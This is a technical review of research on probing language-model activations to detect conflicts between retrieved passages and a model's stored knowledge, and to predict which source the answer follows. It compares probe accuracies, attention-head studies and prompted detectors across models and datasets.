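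The divergence drops once in each model as depth increases, and some of the drops are large. In the 8B model, it falls from 0.545 at layer 4 to 0.232 at layer 8, which is lower than at layer 2. In the 32B model, it is almost as high at a quarter of the depth as at the end, but much lower halfway. In the 4B model, it is lowest at 44% depth, the same depth at which the Llama probes peak.

The researchers also conclude that the conflict signal is stronger in larger models. The highest value rises with model size, from 0.343 to 0.698, but the smallest model's measurements stop at 57% depth, so its true maximum may be higher. The values closest to half depth increase only roughly with size. From the smallest model to the largest, they are 0.343, 0.246, 0.474 and 0.480.

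### Why the two patterns differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how few layers the table covers. It has no measurements between 44% and 89% depth for the 4B and 8B models, so it could miss a peak in divergence at 60% followed by a decline. But it does show higher divergence near the end than at 44%, which is still hard to reconcile with the Llama curves if both methods measure the same thing.

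The two studies probably don't measure the same thing, and one reason is their inputs. Zhao and colleagues' prompts contain a passage and a question, and end with the same token whatever the passage says. ProbeRAG entered each statement by itself. The statements "Colonel Potter was played by Harry Morgan" and "Colonel Potter was played by McLean Stevenson" end in different names, so their final-token vectors differ even before the first layer. That could explain why the divergence is already between 0.2 and 0.33 at layer 2, where the Llama probes were still at chance. Some of the divergence at every layer may therefore come from differences in wording.

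The input also affects the last layers. When the prompt asks a question, these layers prepare the first word of an answer. After a bare statement, they prepare whatever text could plausibly follow. A false statement may lead to a different continuation from a true one, such as a correction, and this would add to the divergence in these layers.

The measures also differ. With groups of equal size, JSD is the average number of bits of information that a hidden state provides about which group it belongs to. It reflects every kind of difference between the groups, including those a linear probe cannot use. If one group formed a ring and the other a cluster at its centre, JSD would be at its maximum, yet a linear probe would do poorly. JSD could therefore rise in the last layers while linear probes became less accurate. JSD is also difficult to estimate for vectors with thousands of coordinates,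 and the result can depend heavily on how researchers simplify the vectors first. This might account for some of the jumps between layers.

The ProbeRAG researchers describe the two groups as linearly separable, based on a t-SNE plot, which arranges the hidden states in two dimensions so that similar ones end up close together. The plot shows two distinct clusters, which become less distinct when irrelevant text surrounds the statements. But t-SNE bends and stretches the original space, so a straight line between the clusters on the plot need not correspond to a flat boundary between the hidden states. The probe the researchers then built has three layers and can learn curved boundaries.

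The third possible explanation is that Qwen models simply process conflicts later than Llama models. Evidence against a large difference of this kind comes from Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They trained probes to recognise whether a model took a name from the prompt or recalled it from its weights, using prompts where only one source was available. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B alike, the two kinds of hidden state overlapped in early layers and separated from the middle layers onwards. Probes on the final layer alone were clearly worse than probes on a weighted average of all layers. For the first generated token, the scores in Qwen2.5-7B were 0.835 and 0.912, and in Llama-3.1-8B 0.841 and 0.919. (The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the two classes.)

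These probes measured something other than knowledge conflict, and a weighted average of all layers could beat the final layer even if no single middle layer does. Still, the near-identical results make it less likely that the model family explains the disagreement. The different inputs and measures seem the better explanation, though only a test of both methods on the same model and prompts could confirm it. Developers of a conflict probe have little reason to rely on a rule such as "use the layer at 44% depth", because training a probe on every layer and choosing the best with held-out questions takes little compute.

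### Recall and copying

To produce a conflict signal at the final position, the model needs information from both its weights and the passage. Popovič and Färber summarise the usual account of how a model recalls a stored fact in three steps. First, information about the subject gathers at the last token of its name, here "Potter". Attention then brings information about the relation, "played by", to the position where the answer will begin. Finally, attention retrieves the answer from what MLPs have computed at earlier positions. Recent work suggests that several such mechanisms operate at once and their effects add up, so the model doesn't recall the fact at a single moment.

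*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found that early attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 models combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract facts about the person or thing and move them to the final position in the prompt. The later heads attend more to names the model recognises. The researchers tested whether recognition causes the extra attention by changing the residual stream at the name's last token along directions that mark the name as known or unknown. This changed the later heads' attention, especially in the heads that extract facts.

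Copying from the passage is a different process. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studied it in Qwen3-8B by isolating a small window of layers to test what those layers can do alone, and by blocking attention between chosen tokens. Late attention layers were enough to copy a name, provided they could attend to the words around it. Those words mostly don't store the name, but blocking them from attending to it earlier on makes later tokens worse at copying it. In the MASH example, words such as "played by" might help later heads find "Stevenson" without containing a copy of it.

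### Memory heads and context heads

When the passage contradicts the stored fact, recalling the fact and copying from the passage give different answers. Two studies from 2024 looked for the components that determine which answer the model gives. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues treated the outcome as a competition between recalling a fact and following a prompt that contradicts it, and examined the roles of attention heads and MLPs. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues proposed that "memory heads" promote the stored answer and "context heads" promote the one in the prompt. If so, switching off the context heads should make the model return to its stored answer.

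The method works well in some cases. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) applied it to Llama2-7B, and the share of questions for which the model gave the correct stored answer rose from 25.9% to 82.0%. The prompts in this test were very simple. Each had a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong capital of a country, followed by the same sentence with the answer left blank. With coherent paragraphs that argued for the false answer, the share rose from 0.2% to only 54.5%.

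Li and colleagues found a likely reason in a Gemma model with 26 layers. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in the single-sentence test, with the changes in probability.

| Test and answer | Layer 8, head 0 | Layer 15, head 6 | Layer 9, head 3 | Layer 13, head 5 |
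|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence: prompt's answer | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Single sentence: stored answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Paragraph: prompt's answer | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Paragraph: stored answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

For the last two heads, the effect reverses. With a single sentence, removing them helps the prompt's answer, so they must have been favouring the stored one. With a paragraph, removing them helps the stored answer. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although a head whose removal favours the prompt's answer would normally count as a memory head. The reversal is the same whatever the label.)

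Removing whole attention blocks or MLPs had equally inconsistent effects. Li and colleagues removed them one at a time, using prompts with no conflict, a contradicting sentence or a contradicting paragraph. Removing the attention block made the stored answer more likely in all three cases in only 6 of the 26 layers. Removing the MLP did so in only one layer, and removing an entire layer never did.

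Removing more heads could also weaken the effect. In the paragraph test, removing the single most helpful head raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

They also show mathematically how one head can come to do both jobs. Their simplified transformer has two layers with one head each. It has to learn stored facts and also a copying task: when a trigger word appears for the second time, the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time. The second head can solve both tasks. It attends to the word to be copied with a strength set by C₁ and to the subject of a stored fact with a strength set by C₂. C₃ and C₄ determine how strongly it then writes the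 copied word and the stored answer. If a prompt contains cues for both tasks, the model gives the stored answer when

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and otherwise copies. The exponentials appear because attention converts its scores into weights by exponentiating them. Under further simplifications, Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training produces such a head. If the first head is then removed, the second can no longer find the word to copy and only recalls facts, although its own weights are unchanged.

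*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) appears to disagree, finding that separate sets of attention heads carried stored and contextual knowledge. An ordinary probe can only detect the property it was trained on, so the researchers built one that takes a name as input and detects information about that name in the hidden states. Special tokens mark the name, and a small trained adjustment to the model's weights processes them. The researchers used this probe to trace how information about different names moved between tokens and from layer to layer, which they call entity flow.

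The two findings may be compatible, because the entity-flow study examines what information heads carry, whereas Li and colleagues measure how removing a head affects the answer. A head could carry information from the passage and still make the stored answer more likely, for example by weakening the passage's answer. Memory heads and context heads could also be separate sets within any one prompt, even if different kinds of prompt place different heads in each set. But the results are evidence against a fixed list of memory and context heads that applies to every conflict.

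The entity-flow study also suggests why both answers can survive in the residual stream. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. If separate heads carry the two kinds of knowledge, the passage's answer doesn't take attention away from the stored one. The researchers found that conflicting knowledge persisted across the layers, while information the two sources agreed on gradually accumulated and influenced the output more as it did.

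### Where the comparison happens

If both answers reach the final position, a probe there might seem to have all it needs. But a linear probe could not detect a conflict merely because two names were present. Suppose the stored answer and the passage's answer each add a vector to the hidden state, and write s(M) and s(S) for the probe's scores for Morgan and Stevenson as stored answers, and p(M) and p(S) for their scores as the passage's answers. Across questions, either name might appear in either role:

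| Stored answer | Passage's answer | Label | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan | Morgan | no conflict | s(M) + p(M) |
| Stevenson | Stevenson | no conflict | s(S) + p(S) |
| Morgan | Stevenson | conflict | s(M) + p(S) |
| Stevenson | Morgan | conflict | s(S) + p(M) |

The first two totals add up to the same amount as the last two, so no choice of weights can give both conflicting cases a higher score than both agreeing ones. A probe that succeeds must be detecting either the result of a comparison that the model has already made or some other feature that tends to accompany conflicts. An attention block or MLP can make such a comparison because, unlike the probe, it is not limited to weighted sums. For example, an MLP could respond when two matching answers reinforce each other, which the accumulation in the entity-flow study might allow.

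It is doubtful that the model compares the two answers at the final position after both have arrived, because the conflict signal may peak too early. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, two of the main heads that move stored facts to the final position are in layers 18 and 20, at about 70% to 77% depth. In Qwen3-8B, late layers are enough to copy a name. If Llama models recall and copy at similar depths, much of this happens after the conflict signal has peaked at 44% depth. However, the depths may differ between models, and earlier heads may bring weaker versions of both answers to the final position.

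Alternatively, the model may make the comparison inside the passage. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so after processing "Colonel Potter was played by", it may already predict "Morgan" from its stored knowledge. The name "Stevenson" then contradicts that prediction, and attention only has to carry a sign of the mismatch to the final position. This would fit the early peak and the ProbeRAG result that hidden states separate even when there is no question to answer, although differences in wording could produce some of that separation. It could also explain how Qwen2.5-7B might register a conflict even though Varlamov and colleagues found little trace of its stored answer at the final position.

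The parts of this account rest on different kinds of evidence. Interventions have shown that recognising a name affects attention to it, that late layers can copy names, and that individual heads can favour either answer. The entity-flow results come from tracing information, so they show where the two answers are present but not what either one causes. The location of the comparison is inferred from the order in which signals appear, and that order comes partly from different models. Blocking attention from the final position to the name in the passage, while leaving the rest of the passage accessible, would help test this inference. If a probe at layer 14 could still detect the conflict, the information would have to be reaching the final position through other tokens, which would support a comparison inside the passage.

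## How accurate detection is across models, datasets and kinds of conflict

Zhao and colleagues report that their linear probe reaches about 90% accuracy for Llama3-8B on NQSwap. They also plot curves for Llama2-7B, and their follow-up study adds an AUROC curve for Gemma2-9B. These curves have no numerical values attached, so they are more useful for locating the peak than for comparing accuracy between models.

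Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found nearly the same accuracy in a different model family. Yen trained linear probes on 852 NQSwap hidden states from the final position in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On held-out examples, the probes averaged 88% accuracy at layer 20 of 28 and 82% at the last layer. Accuracy of about 90% therefore doesn't seem to depend on one model family or one group's code.

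The best layer in the Qwen model, layer 20, is 71% of the way through the network, compared with 41% to 44% for the best layers in the Llama models. Both studies used NQSwap and read activations at the final position, so this is some evidence that conflicts become detectable at a greater relative depth in Qwen models than in Llama models, although the results of Brink and colleagues had made that look less likely.

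In an earlier version of the experiment, Yen split the prompts at random instead of by question. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far worse than guessing, because many test prompts closely resembled a training prompt with the opposite label. When Yen kept each question's pair of prompts together, accuracy rose to 56%.

### From edited facts to retrieved passages

A developer will usually apply a probe to documents unlike its training data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* tests detection on such documents more widely than the NQSwap studies do, using its ProbeRAG detector.

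The researchers trained the detector on MQuAKE, a dataset for knowledge editing, which is the attempt to change single facts in a model's weights. It contains facts in their original and altered forms, and the researchers labeled the originals as agreeing with the model and the altered versions as conflicting with it. They did this for three models and used 1,000 training examples.

The detector has three layers and is not linear, so its results don't show how well a linear probe would do on the same data. The detector also classifies single statements instead of whole passages. GPT-4o first splits the passage into sentences that each contain one fact, and a small text-matching model keeps the ten most relevant to the question. The tested model then processes each sentence separately, and the detector classifies the resulting hidden state. This has the advantage of identifying which sentence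 conflicts, but the splitting and the extra pass through the model add noticeable computation that the NQSwap probes avoid.

On MQuAKE statements held back from training, the detectors were 96.5% to 98.4% accurate, depending on the model. The researchers then applied them without retraining to three other datasets:

- FaithEval, in which the contradiction emerges from a chain of reasoning;
- ConFiQA, which has passages with one or more altered facts;
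- a version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with factual conflicts added.

Accuracy on the SQuAD statements ranged from 79.6% to 88.8%, and each detector scored 9.7 to 17.0 percentage points lower than it did on MQuAKE. The detector for Mistral-7B misclassified 1.6% of MQuAKE statements and 17.4% of SQuAD statements, an error rate about eleven times as high.

All three detectors did worst on SQuAD, where the conflicts are plainly factual, and better on FaithEval, where finding the conflict can take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy may depend more on how closely a text resembles the training data than on how subtle the contradiction is.

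Another experiment suggests that more MQuAKE data would not close the gap. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a two-layer detector trained on 200 examples was 56.4% accurate, barely better than guessing. The standard detector reached 86.7%, apparently on FaithEval, since its accuracy there is the same. A five-layer version with 5,000 examples reached only 87.4%. The researchers changed the number of layers and the amount of data together, so the contribution of each is unclear. But five times the data and a more powerful detector added less than one point, when the standard detector was already about ten points better on MQuAKE. Training on several kinds of text might help more. (Better detection also went with better final answers.)

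### From questions to fact-checking

Yen tested a larger change of task. Some fact-checking programs use a language model to split a text into separate claims before checking them. If the model replaces a false statement with its stored knowledge, the claim contradicts the original text.

Yen produced such cases by changing a year in biographies of 176 well-known people and instructing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to correct errors while splitting the biographies into claims. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. Yen then applied the NQSwap probes, without retraining, to the hidden state at the end of each claim.

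The probes appeared to transfer well only at the last layer, where the AUROC for separating restored years from copied ones was 0.98. It was 0.63 at layer 20, where the probe was most accurate on NQSwap, and 0.28 at layer 13, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yen therefore compared the probes with randomly chosen weights. At the last layer, 95% of the random choices scored between 0.09 and 0.91. After correcting for the number of layers tested, Yen found that only the last layer's probe beat random weights, and only under two of the three methods for drawing them.

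So a high AUROC on a small set of similar texts can mean almost nothing without this comparison. The experiment also shows that the layer that works best on the training data can work poorly on other data. It is a severe test of a conflict probe, though, because the biography contradicts the stored year in both groups of claims, and the label records which source the model followed. Yen also read activations at the end of a generated claim instead of the end of the prompt.

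### Conflicts during long reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering may run into a conflict at any point in their reasoning. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicts token by token in three models that accept images and text. R1-Onevision and Ocean-R1 have 7 billion parameters each, and Llama-3.2V-cot has 11 billion.

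When a prompt includes an image, three kinds of conflict are possible. The image can contradict the model's stored knowledge, as when a boat sails across desert sand. The image can also contradict the text in the prompt, or the text can contradict stored knowledge. Only the last is a knowledge conflict in the sense used here. To create it, the researchers added a list of wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked whether these were the reasons.

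Their probe has four possible outputs, one for each of three kinds of conflict and one for no conflict. The linear version computes a weighted sum for each output and converts the four sums into probabilities that add up to 1. GPT-5 produced the training labels by dividing about 7,500 responses into about 155,000 short factual phrases and marking those that showed a conflict.

These labels mean something different from those in the NQSwap studies. GPT-5 marked a conflict between text and stored knowledge when the probed model's writing accepted a false assumption from the prompt. If the model rejected the assumption, the phrase would normally count as supported. The probe therefore learns to recognise when the model accepts false text, which combines conflict detection with source selection. The researchers also checked claims against TruthfulQA's verified answers, not against a closed-book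 test of each model.

For conflicts between text and stored knowledge, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.984 to 0.986. Conflicts between a picture and stored knowledge were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.959. Another table in the paper gives values that differ from these by up to 0.027, so small gaps between models mean little. These scores use the highest probability the probe gives to any token in a phrase whose beginning and end GPT-5 has already marked. A detector that runs while the model writes doesn't have these markings. For single tokens, the AUROC for conflicts between text and stored knowledge was 0.920 to 0.969.

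The token-level decisions were much less reliable than these scores suggest. The probe missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and raised a false alarm on 11.3% of the others. Conflict tokens made up 4% to 7% of the models' responses, so at these error rates only 17% to 28% of the probe's flags would be correct. Tang and colleagues got better results by combining the signal over a whole response. When they labelled each response with the kind of conflict the probe flagged most often, they identified every conflict between text and stored knowledge in two of the models. But the prompts for these conflicts came from a different dataset and followed a fixed template, so the probe may have recognised the type of prompt rather than the conflict.

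A nonlinear probe with three hidden layers was only slightly more accurate than the linear probe. Averaged over the four outputs, both had a phrase-level AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97 in every model. For single tokens, the nonlinear probe's AUROC was 0.004 to 0.026 higher. The averages are safer to compare than the scores for each output, because the paper's columns for the nonlinear probe may be in the wrong order. As printed, its scores are 0.03 to 0.05 lower on conflicts between text and stored knowledge and 0.03 to 0.04 higher on phrases without conflict, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that it gained less than 0.02.

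The best layers were late ones, layer 20 of 28 in the two 7-billion-parameter models and layer 39 of 40 in the larger one. Both smaller models are based on Qwen2.5, and their best layer is the same as in Yen's experiment on NQSwap. The test responses came from the same benchmark as the training responses, so these figures don't measure how well the probe would do on new kinds of data.

### Detectors that don't read activations

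The most obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the model. Wang, Feng and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023). They had it write about 50 words on each of 9,083 subjects, then made conflicting versions by replacing a name, date or number, or by swapping the subject for another from the same field. They then showed GPT-3.5 one version and asked whether it conflicted with what the model knew.

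GPT-3.5 almost always answered that there was no conflict, so it caught only 14.4% of the conflicts but raised hardly any false alarms. With step-by-step reasoning, it caught 63.9%. The researchers' own method first has the model write about the subject from memory. The model then splits the passage into sentences, compares them one by one with what it wrote, and judges any remaining sentences separately. This method caught 72.8% of the conflicts, but 10.7% of its alarms were false.

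Wang and colleagues summarise these results with F1, which combines precision and recall. It was 0.251 for the direct question, 0.779 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.802 for the sentence-by-sentence method. If half the passages conflicted, as the paired design implies, the accuracies are about 57%, 82% and 82%. The sentence-by-sentence method caught more conflicts than ordinary step-by-step reasoning but also raised more false alarms, so its accuracy was about the same.

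GPT-3.5 did worse when the task included a question and the model had to detect whether the passage conflicted with its knowledge about the answer. The best F1 was 0.621, and a sentence-by-sentence method scored 0.535. This task is closer to what the NQSwap probes do, although some of its passages contained a conflict that was irrelevant to the question.

Newer models are probably better at detecting knowledge conflicts. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes out the passage's claim, its own belief and whether the two conflict before answering. The method made answers more robust in controlled conflicts. But in some model families, accuracy improved while the answers did not change when the researchers altered the written reasoning. The conflict a model reports may therefore have little to do with how it reaches its answer.

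A third approach compares texts. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier to predict whether two retrieved documents contradict each other. The classifier's inputs are the documents' embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. On 5,000 pairs, the classifier was 89.2% accurate, took 120 milliseconds and cost nothing in fees. GPT-4o-mini was 95.1% accurate on the same task, but took 2,340 milliseconds and cost $34. Sending only the uncertain pairs to GPT-4o-mini gave 90.8% accuracy for $12.80.

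These figures are for inter-context conflict, which is conflict within the supplied text. The classifier receives no information about what the answering model has stored in its weights, so it cannot detect when a document contradicts that stored knowledge. Activations may also contain a signal of inter-context conflict. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on such conflicts and found signs of them in the models' internals, even though the models often failed to resolve them.

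ConflictRAG detects conflicts with stored knowledge by having the model answer each question with and without the documents, then using a prompt to compare the answers. This was 81% accurate on 100 examples, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 73% and 89%. The method misses conflicts when the model keeps its stored answer despite a contradicting document, because the two answers match. A probe could in principle detect such cases, because its label doesn't depend on the model's answer.

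### The figures side by side

The table gathers the results. Where a cell has three figures, they are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B, in that order. (The ProbeRAG paper lists a Qwen2.5 detector, although its main experiments use Qwen3-8B.)

| Source | Model | Test data | What the label records | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama3-8B | NQSwap, new questions | passage contradicts stored answer | linear probe | about 90% accuracy |
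| Yen | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | NQSwap, new questions | original or swapped passage | linear probe | 88% accuracy |
| *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* | three models | MQuAKE, held-out statements | original or altered fact | three-layer probe | 97.3%, 96.5%, 98.4% accuracy |
| same | same | FaithEval | statement conflicts with stored knowledge | same, not retrained | 86.7%, 82.8%, 87.4% accuracy |
| same | same | ConFiQA | same | same, not retrained | 87.5%, 84.3%, 88.8% accuracy |
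| same | same | SQuAD with conflicts | same | same, not retrained | 82.2%, 79.6%, 82.6% accuracy |
| Tang and colleagues | three multimodal models, 7B to 11B | held-out responses, text against stored knowledge | model's writing accepts a false text | linear four-class probe | AUROC 0.984 to 0.986 by phrase, 0.920 to 0.969 by token |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3.5 | altered versions of the model's own texts | original or altered text | direct question | F1 0.251 |
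| same | same | same | same | sentence-by-sentence prompting | F1 0.802 |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | GPT-4o-mini | 100 examples | documents contradict stored knowledge | comparison of answers with and without documents | 81% accuracy |
| same | none | 5,000 document pairs | documents contradict each other | embedding classifier | 89.2% accuracy |

The rows differ in their data, labels and measures, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. No row compares a probe with a prompted detector on the same model and passages. The probes score higher than the prompted methods for conflicts with stored knowledge, but GPT-3.5 is an old model and the ConflictRAG sample is small. The compute savings from a probe that reads the final position are much clearer, because both prompted methods require the model to generate extra text.

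All the probe accuracies come from fairly small models of at most 11 billion parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, ProbeRAG reports only the divergence between hidden states, not a detection accuracy.

The ProbeRAG rows give the most useful comparison because the detector stays the same and only the data change. Accuracy is 97% to 98% on the kind of text used for training and roughly 10 to 17 points lower on other datasets. The linear probes on NQSwap have a lower accuracy of about 90%, and they were tested on new questions but not on a new kind of passage. They could lose a similar amount on other datasets, but ProbeRAG uses a different type of probe, so the size of the loss can't be inferred from its results. The embedding classifier in ConflictRAG also did worse on new data, with an F1 of 0.887 on artificially created conflicts and 0.834 on naturally ambiguous questions.

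Such a drop matters most when conflicts are rare. Suppose one statement in twenty conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, and the detector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is equally accurate on conflicting and agreeing statements. About 65% of its alarms would be correct at its MQuAKE accuracy of 97.3%, but only about 20% at its SQuAD accuracy of 82.2%. Developers therefore need to measure a probe's accuracy on labeled examples from their own documents, with a realistic share of conflicts, before they act on its alarms.

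## Predicting which source the answer will follow

A conflict probe can flag the Stevenson passage, but it doesn't indicate whether the model will answer Stevenson or Morgan. To predict that, Zhao and colleagues train further probes with different examples and labels. They keep only the prompts that contain a conflicting passage, let the model answer them, and sort them into those where it gave the passage's answer and those where it gave its stored answer. The probes have the same form as before and read the same vectors at the final position. Every prompt in both groups contains a conflict, so a probe can't tell the groups apart by detecting one.

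Many prompts can fall outside both groups because their answers match neither source. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NQSwap. Of its responses, 49.4% contained only the passage's answer, 33.7% contained only the stored answer, and the remaining 17% contained both or neither. A probe with two possible outputs will still assign each response in that 17% to one source.

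The labels also depend on how thoroughly the researchers edited the passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed dates and other numbers in retrieved passages and counted an answer as coming from memory if the model still gave the original value. At first they edited only the body of each passage, so a text about the 2016 Summer Olympics might give the year as 2029 while its title still had the right one. Depending on the model, the original value was still visible in a title or in the question for 31% to 95% of the answers they had attributed to memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rate of answers from memory. An NQSwap passage that still contains a stray "Spano" creates the same problem, because the model can take the original answer from the passage and the answer will be labeled as coming from memory.

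### Does detection come before the choice?

With Llama3-8B on NQSwap, the source-selection probes improve gradually from the first layer to layer 16. On Macnoise, and with Llama2-7B on both datasets, they peak at about layer 17. The conflict signal peaks a few layers earlier, at layers 13 and 14. Zhao and colleagues take this order to suggest that the model chooses a source after detecting the conflict.

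The order fits that account but doesn't prove it. A peak marks the layer where a weighted sum best separates two groups, and the model may have computed the relevant information earlier. The gradual rise from the first layer suggests that some of it was present well before layer 14.

It is also possible that the model never uses the conflict signal. One set of components might compare the passage with the stored fact without affecting later computation, while another set brings both answers to the final position, where the stronger one determines the output. If this second process takes a few layers longer than the comparison, the peaks would appear in the order that Zhao and colleagues found, even though removing the comparison would not change the model's answers.

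Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, examined the competition between the two answers more directly using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into next-token probabilities as if it were the final one. In all four model families, the probabilities of the passage's answer and the stored answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network. In a 32-layer model, the second half starts at layer 17, so the timing agrees with the source-selection probes, but this doesn't establish whether an earlier conflict signal contributed.

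Researchers could test whether the model uses the conflict probe's direction at layer 14 to choose a source by removing that direction and checking whether the answers then follow different sources. The closest existing evidence comes from Lou and colleagues, who shifted the answers of four models towards either source by moving the hidden state along a single direction. They found the direction by comparing question-only prompts with prompts that also contained a conflicting passage, so it may also reflect other effects of adding a passage. Directions based on agreeing or irrelevant passages worked less well, which suggests that the conflict itself matters. But the experiment doesn't separate detecting a conflict from choosing a source.

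### Skewed hidden states

Zhao and colleagues also compared the overall shape of the hidden states. On NQSwap, the hidden states of Llama3-8B at layers 20 to 30 are more skewed when the model follows the passage than when it follows its stored answer. In Llama2-7B, the difference starts at layer 17, and similar patterns appear on Macnoise and ConflictQA. "Skewed" here means that a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest. (In statistics, the word usually means that the values lean to one side.)

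The researchers measured this in three ways. One was kurtosis, which they calculated by raising each number's distance from the average to the fourth power, which makes outliers count heavily, then averaging the results and dividing by the square of the variance.

The Hoyer measure compares two ways of calculating a vector's size. The L1 norm is the sum of the numbers' sizes, as in the L1 penalty, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a vector of n numbers,

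Hoyer = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

which is 0 if all the numbers have the same size and 1 if only one of them is not zero.

The Gini index is best known as a measure of income inequality. For a vector, it is the average difference in size between pairs of coordinates, divided by twice the average size. It ranges from 0, for perfect equality, to 1. Yang and colleagues use a version of it to measure how unevenly a summary draws on its sources.

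The table applies these measures to two invented vectors of eight numbers.

| | Even vector | Skewed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 3, −3, 2, −2, 2, −2, 1, −1 | 4, −4, 1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| L1 norm | 16 | 12 |
| L2 norm | 6 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Hoyer | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Gini | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Doubling every number in a vector would double both norms but leave kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in either norm between the two groups of hidden states, so the skewed ones are not simply larger. But the Hoyer measure depends only on the ratio of the two norms, so this ratio must differ at least slightly between the groups. Each norm probably varies too much from prompt to prompt for a small difference in the ratio to show up in either one.

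The source-selection probes are unlikely to be detecting skewness. In Llama3-8B on NQSwap, skewness appears about four layers after the probes' peak, and the probes take a weighted sum of activations, which cannot calculate any of the three skewness measures. Skewness may be a by-product of how later layers prepare a copied answer, although the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs show no such pattern. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, which have no special status in the residual stream.

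### Probes at subject and relation tokens

In another study from October 2024, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues trained source-selection probes at several positions in the prompt. They gave four models a false statement followed by the same statement with its ending missing, such as "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by". Mistral-7B completed this example from memory with "Microsoft", but when given the false statement that the Kingdom of Hungary had its capital in Connecticut, it repeated "Connecticut". The researchers chose false endings to which the model assigned very low probability, so these conflicts are more blatant than most.

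The probes used activations from the last token of the false name, the repeated subject ("OneDrive") or the repeated relation ("is owned by"). The relation token gave the best accuracy, about 80% from the middle layers on, compared with 50% for guessing. The relation ends the prompt in this format, so its last token is also the final position, where Zhao and colleagues take their readings. The probes did better than chance even at the false name, before the prompt repeats the subject. MLP activations predicted the source better than attention outputs.

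Tighidet and colleagues sorted the facts into eight groups, such as religion, or products and employment, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training data. As a control, they probed the first token of the prompt, which the model processes before it reaches the false name. Accuracy on that token was about 50% in three models and slightly higher in Pythia-1.4B.

This control doesn't rule out that the probes detect how well the model knows the subject. Tighidet and colleagues found that the models answered from memory more often when the subject was common in a large collection of training text, so a probe could use familiarity to predict the source. The first token may reveal little about that familiarity, because it may be only a fragment of the name or the word "The". The researchers describe their result as a correlation that doesn't explain how the model selects a source.

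### From questions to code

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested whether a probe trained on factual questions about national capitals and Olympic gold medallists also works for programming. They used Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For the programming test, they had a model solve a Python task, then gave it the task again with a statement that a function or operator from its solution no longer existed. If the new solution still used that function or operator, they counted the answer as coming from stored knowledge.

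Within each domain, the probes were very accurate. On questions, accuracy rose from 66% or 67% at the first layer to 97.6% at the last layer of the smallest model and 99.4% at the last layer of the largest. On code, accuracy passed 99% within the first ten layers of every model.

These probes may have learned to detect conflicts rather than to predict the answer's source. Bae and colleagues describe them as identifying the source, but they list their data as conflicting statements and true statements, which would be labels for conflict detection. The results also fit conflict detection better. About 67% of the question statements are conflicting, so a probe that always predicted "conflict" would match the accuracy at the first layer. The code data has 234 statements of each kind, and many probes trained on questions score exactly 50.00% on it, as they would if they put every prompt in the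 same class. The models kept using the old function or operator in most cases, so if the labels were for the answer's source, a probe that put every prompt in the same class would score far from 50% unless the researchers had balanced the groups.

Accuracy on transfer from questions to code stayed near 50% at most layers, with a few peaks. The highest was 80.65%, at layer 20 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 56.5%, 63.1% and 72.7% at layers 18, 19 and 21, and returned to 50% at layer 22. Bae and colleagues see this as a sign that a more general representation of conflict begins to emerge in larger models.

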